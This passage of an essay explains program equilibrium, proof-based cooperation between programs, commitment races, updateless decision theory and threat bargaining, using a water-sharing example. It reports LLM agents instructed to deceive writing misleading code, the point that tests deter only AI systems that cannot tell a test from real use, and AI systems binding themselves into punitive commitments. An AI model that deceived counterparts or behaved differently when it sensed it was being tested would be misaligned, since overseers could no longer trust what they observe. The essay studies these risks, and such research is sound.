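At the canal, both programs cooperate, and Alice and Bob get 2 each. If Bob submits any other program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Defection no longer dominates, because if Bob switches to a program that defects, Alice's program defects too. The rule resembles a legal contract. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, each party's commitment in a contract depends on the other's.

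The scheme works only if the computer runs the same programs that the players read. *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people can't, which makes such games a natural model of dealings between AI agents. But *Conditional Recall* warns that owners may be able to hide part of their code or change it after an inspection, in which case Bob could show Alice one program and run another.

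Comparing texts is also a brittle test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player adds a comment to a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the two versions defect against each other, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The player could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance. Two programs that differ only in swapping the names "wet" and "dry" would also defect against each other, although the concepts behind those names would be isomorphic in Wentworth and Lorell's sense.

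### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs by coding them as numbers. If everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

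The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Alice's will cooperate if it can prove that Bob's will, and vice versa. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with these rules. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. For any statement P, if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. We write □A for "A is provable". The argument has five steps, and Peano Arithmetic can prove each of the first four:

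1. From the code of the two programs, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. So if □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can derive a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

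Step 5 may seem surprising, so here is why Löb's theorem holds. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. We can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. A proof can be checked mechanically, so it is also provable that S is provable. Combining that proof with the proof of S gives a proof of P, and by step 4, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true. This is what S states, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows. All of this reasoning can take place inside Peano Arithmetic.

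The programs cooperate because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. If both instead followed the seemingly more generous rule of cooperating unless they found a proof that the other would defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both would defect.

FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. For this second proof, it uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because it otherwise couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates with itself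 and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

These results assume that programs can search through infinitely many proofs, which real computers can't do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) applies it to programs such as DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a fixed number of symbols, that the other program will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if this limit is large enough, even though it might seem that each would have to prove that the other had proved that it had proved something, and so on forever.

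Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result and others with the proof checker Lean. They also settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

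These outcomes come from mathematical arguments, because checking every proof up to the length limit is impractical, even though there are finitely many. The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. If Bob's program cooperates only because its search fails, Alice's program has to prove that failure within its limit, and nobody knows how long such a proof must be.

### Running the other program

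Alice's program could find out what Bob's will do by running it, but if Bob's program also runs hers, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating without running the opponent's program. The rest of the time, it runs the opponent's program to see how that program would act against it, and copies the action.

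Suppose the chance is 1%. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without running a simulation, which happens after 100 programs on average. Each earlier program then copies the choice of the one it simulated, so the two original programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulating program cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector gets 0.03 on average.

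We can also work out how well Bob could do with any other program. Let p be the probability that his program cooperates, and let e be the chance that Alice's cooperates without looking. Hers cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, so Bob's average payoff is

3 × [e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p

If e is less than two-thirds, this is largest when p is 1, so Bob does best by always cooperating.

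Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program simulates its opponent instead of observing a move from an earlier round. Programs of this kind are also less brittle than CliqueBot. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, points out that these programs treat any two opponents that act the same way alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference.

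### Many binding deals

Program equilibrium makes a deal binding but doesn't determine which deal the players reach. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. Economists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. According to Glass, simulation-based programs can't sustain all of these payoffs unless they have a shared source of randomness.

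Suppose Alice and Bob return to dividing the 10 units of water, where each demands an amount and both get nothing if the demands exceed 10. They could submit identical programs with this rule:

*If the two texts are identical, demand 7 for Alice and 3 for Bob. Otherwise, demand 10.*

If Bob changes his program, Alice's program demands all the water and he gets nothing, so he has no reason to change it. But the same is true if we replace 7 and 3 with 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or even 3 and 3, which wastes 4 units. If Alice's program could also flood the farm, it could hold Bob's payoff to −6, and the theorem would cover deals that leave him worse off than no deal.

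Alice and Bob must also agree on the text before they submit it. If her program divides the water 6.25 to 3.75 and his divides it equally, the texts differ, both programs demand 10 units, and nobody gets any water. FairBot doesn't require identical texts, but its author must specify which action counts as cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative action, whereas at the reservoir Alice's program might count a demand of 3.75 from Bob as cooperation and a demand of 5 as defection.

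Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ability to commit doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching programs. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. In the first, everybody cooperates and gets 2. In the second, everybody defects and gets 0. The third is a mixed equilibrium that gives 1.5 on average.

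They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every randomly started population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with a larger set of ten programs. This is some reason to expect cooperation, but the outcome depends on which programs are available at the start. Mutual cooperation was also the best outcome for everyone in that game, so the result doesn't show which split of the water a population would reach.

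### Language models with visible strategies

Proof-based programs work well in theory, but few people would write one to negotiate over water. Language models can read ordinary code and prose, so researchers have started to test them in games where players can see each other's strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the programs' class names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Alice needs to know more than this, because a program that always cooperates and one that punishes defectors would both get a "yes" but call for different responses.

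They then had a model called Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. It rewrote them over ten rounds and could see the opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead a reader. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to a limited extent.

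Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated which types of agent would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximizers took over. Visible code therefore didn't reliably favour honest agents. Both games had many moves, and agents could also see their opponents' past play, so the results don't isolate the effect of reading code. The programs relied on their opponents' code mostly in the first round.

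Glass replaced code with plain language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so an equal split gives each player 3.43, while keeping everything gives the dictator 4.11 and the other player 0.

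Glass tested nine strategies, playing each against all nine, including a copy of itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also judged the 81 pairings and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of them, respectively.

When Mirror plays itself, its rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, as FairBot's seems to be. FairBot cooperates because of Löb's theorem, whereas Mirror cooperated because the model judging the game happened to choose that reading, as Glass acknowledges. Another judge could choose differently without misreading either document.

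The tournament also provides the commitment that Alice and Bob lack. The judge applied each strategy as written, so nobody could publish Mirror and then take the money. The tournament therefore tests what conditional strategies earn once they are binding. Seven of the nine strategies were conditional, which helped them find partners.

Binding strategies can still clash over what is fair, even when the agents understand each other's rules perfectly. One strategy took from anyone who was generous to takers, to make taking unprofitable. Another took from anyone who would exploit a generous player. Both shared with cooperators and punished takers, but this normative disagreement led them to punish each other too.

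### Could an intention be a shared concept?

Shared concepts have one clear use here, which is to give a promise's terms the same meaning in both agents' programs. If Alice's program looks for a proof that Bob's will "clear the canal", the proof is useful only if "clear" means the same in both. A natural latent could supply that shared term, but not a reason to act on it. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem covers latents over observables that both agents predict alike, such as the readings of two gauges, but not how Bob decides what to do.

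But Bob's acts are also observable, so we can ask whether his intentions could be a natural latent over them. Wentworth and Lorell don't make this argument, and the reasoning for and against it is our own.

Suppose half of all farmers are reliable and keep 90% of their promises, while the rest keep 50%. Let X1 be Bob's record on 20 promises to the miller, and X2 his record on 20 promises to the town. Once we know which type he is, one record adds nothing to our predictions about the other, so his type mediates between them. We calculate that each record leaves 0.065 bits of uncertainty about his type, less than the 0.081 bits that a gauge leaves about the season. Bob's reliability is therefore about as good a natural latent as the season. If the miller predicts the two records as Alice does, and his model explains why they tend to match, he must have a close counterpart to her concept of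 reliability. She could ask him whether Bob is reliable and expect to understand the answer.

Unlike the weather, Bob gains by appearing reliable. Suppose some farmers keep small promises as often as reliable ones do, but break any promise when enough is at stake. No record of small promises, however long, can distinguish these opportunists from reliable farmers. If the two types are equally common, a good record leaves Alice with a full bit of uncertainty about which type Bob is, so redundancy fails for his type. The latent she and the miller share is "keeps small promises", which doesn't determine whether Bob will clear the canal.

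Alice could include the canal itself among the observables, but then she and Bob would no longer make the same predictions. If Bob has already decided to break his promise, he gives a broken promise a probability near 100%, while she might give it 50%. The theorem doesn't apply to agents who disagree in this way.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result about programs that see only part of each other. They call a deviation undetectable if a player can replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If both players can always do this, the programs can sustain only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. They compare the problem to testing an AI system, where tests can deter bad behaviour only if the system can't tell a test from the real thing. Bob can recognise his small promises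 as tests, since he can easily see how little is at stake.

Their simulations also showed that partial information can be enough. As programs learned more about their opponents, cooperation generally rose, except in a few narrow ranges where they knew very little. In the canal example, suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that clears the canal unless a check of the other's program raises an alarm. If the check never raises a false alarm, Bob gets 2 by being honest. If it catches a dishonest program with probability q, he gets 3 × (1 − q) on average by cheating. He therefore does better by being honest if the check catches more than a third of dishonest programs. If it also raises a false alarm for 10% of honest programs, it must catch more than 40% of dishonest ones.

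These thresholds apply to the best disguise Bob could devise, not to the average cheat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents wrote misleading code when told to, so a check that works on ordinary programs might catch far fewer of theirs. A check of Bob's small promises would flag an opportunist no more often than an honest farmer, so the opportunist would gain by cheating whatever the rate of false alarms.

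## Racing to commit, and policies fixed before the evidence

The devices that make a promise binding can also make a demand binding. Suppose Alice publishes a program that will ask for 6 of the 10 units of water whatever Bob does. If Bob reads it before he chooses, the best he can do is ask for the remaining 4. If Bob instead publishes such a program and Alice reads it before she chooses, Alice is left with 4. If both publish before either has read the other's program, their demands add up to 12 units and neither gets any water.

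In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, called such a situation a commitment race. Each party gains by binding itself before the other does, but both lose if both bind themselves. The table shows the race at the reservoir. A moderate agent asks for 5 units but settles for 4 if the other has already committed to 6.

| | Bob is moderate | Bob binds himself to 6 |
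|---|---|---|
| Alice is moderate | 5 each | Alice 4, Bob 6 |
| Alice binds herself to 6 | Alice 6, Bob 4 | 0 each |

Let p be the chance that Bob has bound himself without Alice knowing. Alice gets 6 × (1 − p) units on average if she binds herself too, and 5 × (1 − p) + 4p, or 5 − p, if she is moderate. Binding is better for her when p is less than one-fifth. If each of them bound one time in five and expected the other to do the same, neither would gain by changing. Each would then get 4.8 units on average instead of 5, because in 1 season in 25 both would bind and the water would go to waste.

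Kokotajlo considers agents that judge their options only by what will happen next and ignore how those options came about. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, and says they are both bullies and cowards. They make demands when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in when the other side has made a demand they can't change.

### Why thinking longer can hurt

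Alice's ability to find out what Bob has done can leave her one unit worse off, although information usually can't hurt somebody who is free to ignore it. If Bob knows that she will find out and adapt, he binds himself, because that gets him 6 units for certain and being moderate gets him only 5. If he knows that she can't find out, she may have bound herself as well, and he does better to be moderate if he thinks the chance of this is above one-fifth.

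She could also lose that unit without reading a letter, by working out what somebody in Bob's position would demand. If Bob predicts that she will work this out and give way, he has in effect moved first, even if he publishes his program a year after she chooses. Kokotajlo therefore says that "first" and "later" depend on whether an agent has already learned about the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, not on clock time.

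The race therefore pushes agents to bind themselves early, when they know the least about bargaining and about each other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game and taking the larger share of a pot or letting the pot grow. Both gain by waiting, but each does best by stopping just before the other would. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet many years later, they are locked into a war, although both only meant to defend themselves.

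One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other party knows about it. In Chicken, a driver can throw out her steering wheel to show that she won't swerve, but this has no effect on a driver wearing a blindfold. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, since the driver resolves to act on her existing beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice. The reservoir example supports his reply. Suppose Alice announces that she will choose without reading anything from Bob. If he expects her to ask for 5, his best reply is 5, but if he expects her to ask for 6, his best reply is 4, so Alice can win the race by refusing to look.

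Another objection is that people rarely end up in such fights. Kokotajlo answered that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't carry out the threat. An AI system, however, might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

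### A policy for a coin that has already landed

An agent could also bind itself by the way it makes decisions. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and follows that policy whatever it later learns.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard illustration. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people would do, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted you would pay the $100 after tails. Omega will never come back, and paying now will get you nothing.

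An agent that updates on the result refuses to pay, because it now gives heads a probability of zero. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Somebody who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. Nesov rules this out, because you learn about the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract, since it pays because paying was part of the best policy from the point of view of its prior.

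We calculate that paying is the better policy whenever Omega's prediction is more than 50.5% likely to be right. The result depends much more on who else you thought you might meet. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an opposite being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is the opposite being is s. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − s) and refusing is worth $10,000 × s, so refusing is the better policy once s is above about a third. Even if you are facing Omega when you decide, your policy still depends on how likely you once thought you were to meet the other being.

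Kokotajlo says that going updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once. Alice could sign separate contracts about coin tosses, Bob's demands and the miller's demands as each occurred to her. If she becomes updateless instead, she acts as if she had signed every contract that her prior favours at the moment she fixes it, including contracts for situations she has never pictured. This can help her in a race to commit, because Bob gains nothing by making his demand first if he knows that news of it won't change her policy. But she has also fixed all these commitments using only what she knew at that moment. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

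An updateless agent can still learn. Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information, and said that learning means responding to news as one's past self would have wanted. If Alice's policy is to open the gates when her gauge reads dry, she has to read the gauge to follow it. An agent that updates and one that doesn't would treat the gauge the same way, because the weather doesn't depend on how Alice responds to it. The two agents differ when someone else predicts the response, as Omega does and Bob might.

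### What the policy stakes on the prior

Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argues that it doesn't solve the problem of commitment races. An updateless agent does what looks best from its prior, and under some priors, racing looks best.

Suppose Alice and Bob each fix a policy before they learn anything about the other, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to the other being moderate. Binding is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units and moderation is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, so both bind themselves and get nothing. Their arithmetic is correct, and both have followed the updateless recipe exactly. The table shows how the recommendation changes with the prior:

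| Prior probability that the other is moderate | Value of binding to 6 | Value of being moderate | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 4.95 | Bind |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.9 | Bind |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | Moderate |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Moderate |

The most trusting agents are the ones that race, because they see the least danger in it.

A more careful policy for Alice is to ask for 6 unless she finds that Bob has already bound himself, and in that case to take 4. But Bob may be able to predict this. Suppose there is a chance c that Bob is stubborn and will demand 6 whatever she does, and that otherwise he foresees her policy and chooses his best reply. If she would give way to a demand of 6, both kinds of Bob demand 6 and she gets 4. If she would never give way, she gets 6 from a Bob who foresees this and nothing from a stubborn one, so she gets 6 × (1 − c)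 on average. Never giving way is better for her if c is less than one-third.

Soto regards this as a fundamental trade-off. If an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about the other side, it can avoid disasters, but the other side can use this to steer it. If it doesn't, nobody can steer it, but it can't avoid a crash that it sees coming. Which of these matters more depends on c. The agent has to decide before it has learned what c ought to be, and it may decide badly if it has thought about bargaining for only three seconds.

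Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on only moves the problem to that decision. If Alice's decision about what to ignore depends on everything she has learned, Bob can influence it. If it doesn't, she might as well have fixed her policy at the beginning.

The trade-off also applies to facts that an agent could calculate. Omega could use the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin. A policy of paying looks good before you calculate the digit, but afterwards you have nothing left to gain from it. One reader suggested that agents should ignore what they observe but always act on what they calculate, so that no agent would have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. That would remove one cause of commitment races for agents that adopted it. Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they had finished calculating,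 and an agent that does finish could lose to one that doesn't.

Demski illustrated the problem with never updating using a repeated version of Nesov's example. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, based on the same coin toss. Your prior still gives heads a 50% chance, so the argument for paying is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. By then you have paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that you have known for two years didn't happen. Demski suggested that a sensible agent might be updateless about a fact for a while but should eventually accept it. In a commitment race, however, rivals who know that an agent eventually accepts facts have a reason to hold out until it does.

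### Same predictions, different priors

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that agents make the same predictions about some observables. Agents usually agree like this because they have seen the same evidence. Suppose Alice starts out expecting half of all seasons to be wet, as confidently as if she had seen 2 seasons, and Bob expects 90% to be wet, as confidently as if he had seen 10. After they both read the same record of 1,000 seasons, half of them wet, their predictions nearly match, with Alice expecting 50% of future seasons to be wet and Bob expecting 50.4%.

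An updateless policy depends on what the agents believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose Omega plays its game with both Alice and Bob, using one coin, and shows them that it landed tails. Alice had thought the coin was fair, so her policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950. Bob had heard that the coin was loaded toward tails and gave heads a probability of 0.5%, so for him the same policy had an expected value of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50. If both are updateless, Alice pays and Bob refuses, even though they may agree about everything they will ever observe.

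Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss updatelessness, and the conclusion here is our own. Many different priors lead to the same predictions once enough evidence is in. The theorem uses only those predictions, so Alice can be assured by a natural latent that Bob has her concept of a season, yet learn nothing from it about the prior that fixed his policy. If they had started with the same beliefs about everything, including each other, they might have chosen compatible policies, but the theorem gives them no reason to think they started with the same beliefs.

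The reservoir race shows that two agents can agree about predictions and still fail to reach a deal. Once Alice and Bob have both bound themselves to 6, they can read each other's programs, and both will predict that the deal is about to fail. They also mean the same thing by "6 units", "season" and "deal". They still get nothing, because each chose a policy by weighing possibilities that they now know to be false.

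Shared concepts might even make it more tempting to race to commit first, because Alice's commitment influences Bob only if he understands it. If he mistook "6 units whatever you do" for an opening offer, he would ask for 5 and both would lose the water, so she would have less reason to commit.

They could use their common language to compare priors before either fixed a policy, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Bob wants Alice to think he is probably stubborn, since she gives way once c is above one-third. A claim to be stubborn is cheap talk, and a moderate Bob would make it as readily as a stubborn one.

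### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to somebody who seems committed. If Alice binds herself to a demand of 6, Bob can refuse at random, and she gains nothing, however early she bound herself. Yudkowsky expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover every such case. When he came to decision theory, he similarly suspected that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well would find something better than mutual defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

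To test the rule on a mixed population, suppose some of the people Bob meets are stubborn and demand 6 from everyone, while the rest foresee his policy and choose their best reply. If he always gives way, everyone demands 6 and he gets 4. If he uses random refusal, those who foresee it ask for 5, so he gets 5 from them and an average of 3.33 from the stubborn. If he binds himself to demanding 6, he gets 6 from those who foresee it and nothing from the stubborn.

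| Share of stubborn people | Bob always gives way | Random refusal | Bob binds himself to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| 30% | 4 | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 4 | 3.83 | 1.80 |

Random refusal does best when the stubborn share is between about 23% and 60%. If the share is higher, Bob would rather give way. If it is lower, he would rather bind himself, because everyone else will yield to him. Binding himself loses this advantage if the others also refuse unfair demands at random, since he would then get just under 5 from them on average. So Yudkowsky's rule protects a population that has already adopted it, but to rely on that protection an agent has to expect that others have adopted the rule, and that expectation is again part of its prior.

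Soto made the related objection that Alice could go further and punish Bob for refusing her, by an amount that depends on how far his idea of fairness is from hers. If Bob responded to incentives, he would then adopt her idea. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't escalate in this way or reward anyone who did. Soto accepted that such agents were conceivable but saw no reason to expect most agents to be like that. He also doubted that greater intelligence would make coordination easier. As a Go player improves, it finds humans easier to beat but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

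Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 with little progress and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. He thought the solution might just be for everybody to race as cleverly as they could.

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. He worried about agents that fall short of that, such as an AI system that picks up textbook game theory early and learns to give its best response to whatever it faces. He added that the incentive to race weakens if many agents resist exploitation, as people often do. In the reservoir example, binding oneself stops being worthwhile once the chance of a clash reaches one-fifth. An agent could also put off thinking about what its rivals might commit to until it had studied bargaining in general. This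 seems sensible, but it protects Alice only if she thinks of it before she has learned too much about Bob, and it doesn't stop him from binding himself in the meantime.

### Committing to a procedure

If Alice must commit early, she could commit to a procedure. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested committing to something like Clifton's collaborative game specification, with a model based on whatever both parties know when they meet. New evidence about Bob's fields would then change the split without weakening her commitment. Kokotajlo thought the idea reasonable, but other commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to believe this one was safe.

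A reader of Soto's argument proposed, more ambitiously, that updateless agents choose among joint policies, which are plans for everyone involved. They would score each plan with a social choice rule, which combines the parties' payoffs into one ranking. If they all used the Nash product, they would pick the equal split at the reservoir, and none of them would choose a demand alone.

The proposal works if the agents use the same rule. If Alice scored plans by Kalai and Smorodinsky's standard instead, she and Bob would choose incompatible plans, so they would have to agree about fairness before binding themselves. They would also need some confidence that others will do their part. If Bob accepted 4 units whenever Alice departed from the plan, she would gain by departing, so the plan needs a penalty such as random refusal. Soto added that an agent has to think about what the others will do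 before it can find the joint policy, and an agent in a commitment race may see that thinking as risky. He considered this kind of agreement one of the likelier ways for capable agents to coordinate, provided enough of them start out expecting it to work.

### Revising a prior that left something out

So far Alice has known all the possibilities and only had to weigh them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that fix a policy before some relevant possibility has occurred to them. An agent under pressure to commit early might do so without ever having considered that a partner could have a different attitude to fairness.

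They use a game of Chicken in which the other player can predict Alice's policy and moves first. An ordinary predictor gives way if it foresees that she will always press on, but a "crazy" predictor presses on regardless. Alice's payoff is 0 if she presses on and the other gives way, −1 if she gives way to a predictor that presses on, and −10 if both press on. If c is the probability that the predictor is crazy, never giving way is worth −10c on average. Giving way is worth −1, because an ordinary predictor would foresee this and press on too. Alice should therefore be ready to give way if c is above 1/10.

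An updateless Alice with a prior of 1/20 that the other player is crazy never gives way. If she sees the other player press on, she can be certain it is crazy, because an ordinary predictor would have yielded to her. She still presses on and loses 10.

Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors, so she expects everybody to yield, and then the other player presses on. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to her plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have started with had she thought of crazy predictors, and follows the best policy under that prior. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, c is 1/2 and she gives way. This differs from ordinary updating because she only adds the type she had missed and doesn't use the other player's move as evidence about the types she already had in mind.

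The weakness is that an ordinary predictor can foresee this too, and can press on to make Alice think of crazy predictors and give way. Macé and colleagues show that in some games no policy can be both the best by the revised prior and safe from this exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, and the reservoir example suggests why. If half of all farmers were stubborn, Alice would get 4 units by giving way and 3 on average by never giving way, so making herself safe from exploitation would leave her with one unit less on average.

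Open-mindedness would have prevented a crash that happened because Alice and Bob had overlooked a possibility. It doesn't prevent the crash when each gives the other a 0.9 chance of being moderate, because both have already considered that the other might be firm, but have given it too little weight. An author of the original proposal comments under *In defense of open minded UDT* that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors. This reflection might lead Alice and Bob to the same prior if an objectively correct one exists, but the commenter leaves open whether it does.

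One principle is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how an agent divides the possibilities. If Alice recognizes two types of farmer, ordinary and stubborn, c is 1/2 and she gives way at the reservoir. If she recognizes three types of ordinary farmer and one stubborn type, c is 1/4 and she never gives way. Natural latents might help a little, though Macé and colleagues don't suggest this. If the same few types explained the bargaining records that both agents had read, the agents would at least divide the possibilities in the same way, but they would still have to agree on the principle.

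### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol leaves the agents' priors alone and changes how they make commitments. Its name comes from a version of Chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out of the window comes back, so the driver has one chance to catch it. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the time of each one. The rules are as follows:

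1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its author can cancel it until then.
2. Before the delay ends, the author submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment and reveals it afterwards. Anybody who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so authors have a reason to keep it secret.
3. A later commitment can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but not the other way round.

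Suppose Alice publishes a demand for 6 units on Monday, and Bob, who hasn't seen it, does the same on Tuesday. The delay is a week, so both have time to notice that the demands clash and that hers came first. Bob can submit the decision "cancel my demand if Alice keeps hers". If she keeps it, he gets 4 units instead of the nothing he would get by holding firm. If she cancels, he gets 6 with either decision, so the conditional one is never worse for him. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her demand, and they divide the water 6 to 4.

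The agents still race, but for the earlier time stamp, and the loser is only 1 unit worse off than with an equal split. The delay could also leave time to find a better deal. In the protocol's example, the second driver offers to stop both cars, admit publicly that the first is braver and pay her 1 unit. This raises her payoff from 10 to 11 and his from −20 to −1. A further rule makes this possible by letting the first driver make her decision depend on his offer. At the reservoir there is no better deal to find, since a 6–4 split already uses all the water.

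The protocol works only if agents make their commitments inside it. A party that expects to be slow would welcome the rules, but one that can commit faster elsewhere would not. Bob could also hire an agent to submit his sealed decision and then announce it publicly, which would bring back the race that the secrecy was meant to prevent. He might ignore a clash to gain a reputation for ruthlessness, and the protocol's designer left open how to prevent that.

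The argument that Bob will cancel assumes that he chooses his sealed decision after comparing the time stamps, which an updateless agent may not do. If he had resolved before joining never to cancel, and Alice knew it, she would get 4 units by cancelling and nothing by holding firm. He would win the race even though his demand came second, and the protocol's clock would not record when he made that resolution.

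## Extortion and what counts as a threat

Alice can bind herself to a demand, but she can also bind herself to flooding the farm if talks fail, in which case she would lose 1 unit and Bob would lose 6. Extortion means gaining concessions by threatening an act like this, which would harm the threatener as well as the target.

### How a threat moves the split

Nash extended his theory of bargaining in 1953 to cover situations in which threats play a role. His earlier theory took the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no agreement, as given. In the new theory, each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine that point. The theory assumes that something forces the players to carry out their threats, since nobody would believe the threats otherwise.

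If Alice binds herself to the flood, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −6). If Alice gets a units and Bob gets 10 − a, the product that the Nash solution maximizes is

(a + 1) × (16 − a)

The two factors always add up to 17, so their product is largest when both are 8.5. With the threat, Alice gets 7.5 units and Bob 2.5, instead of 5 each, and she never has to open the gates.

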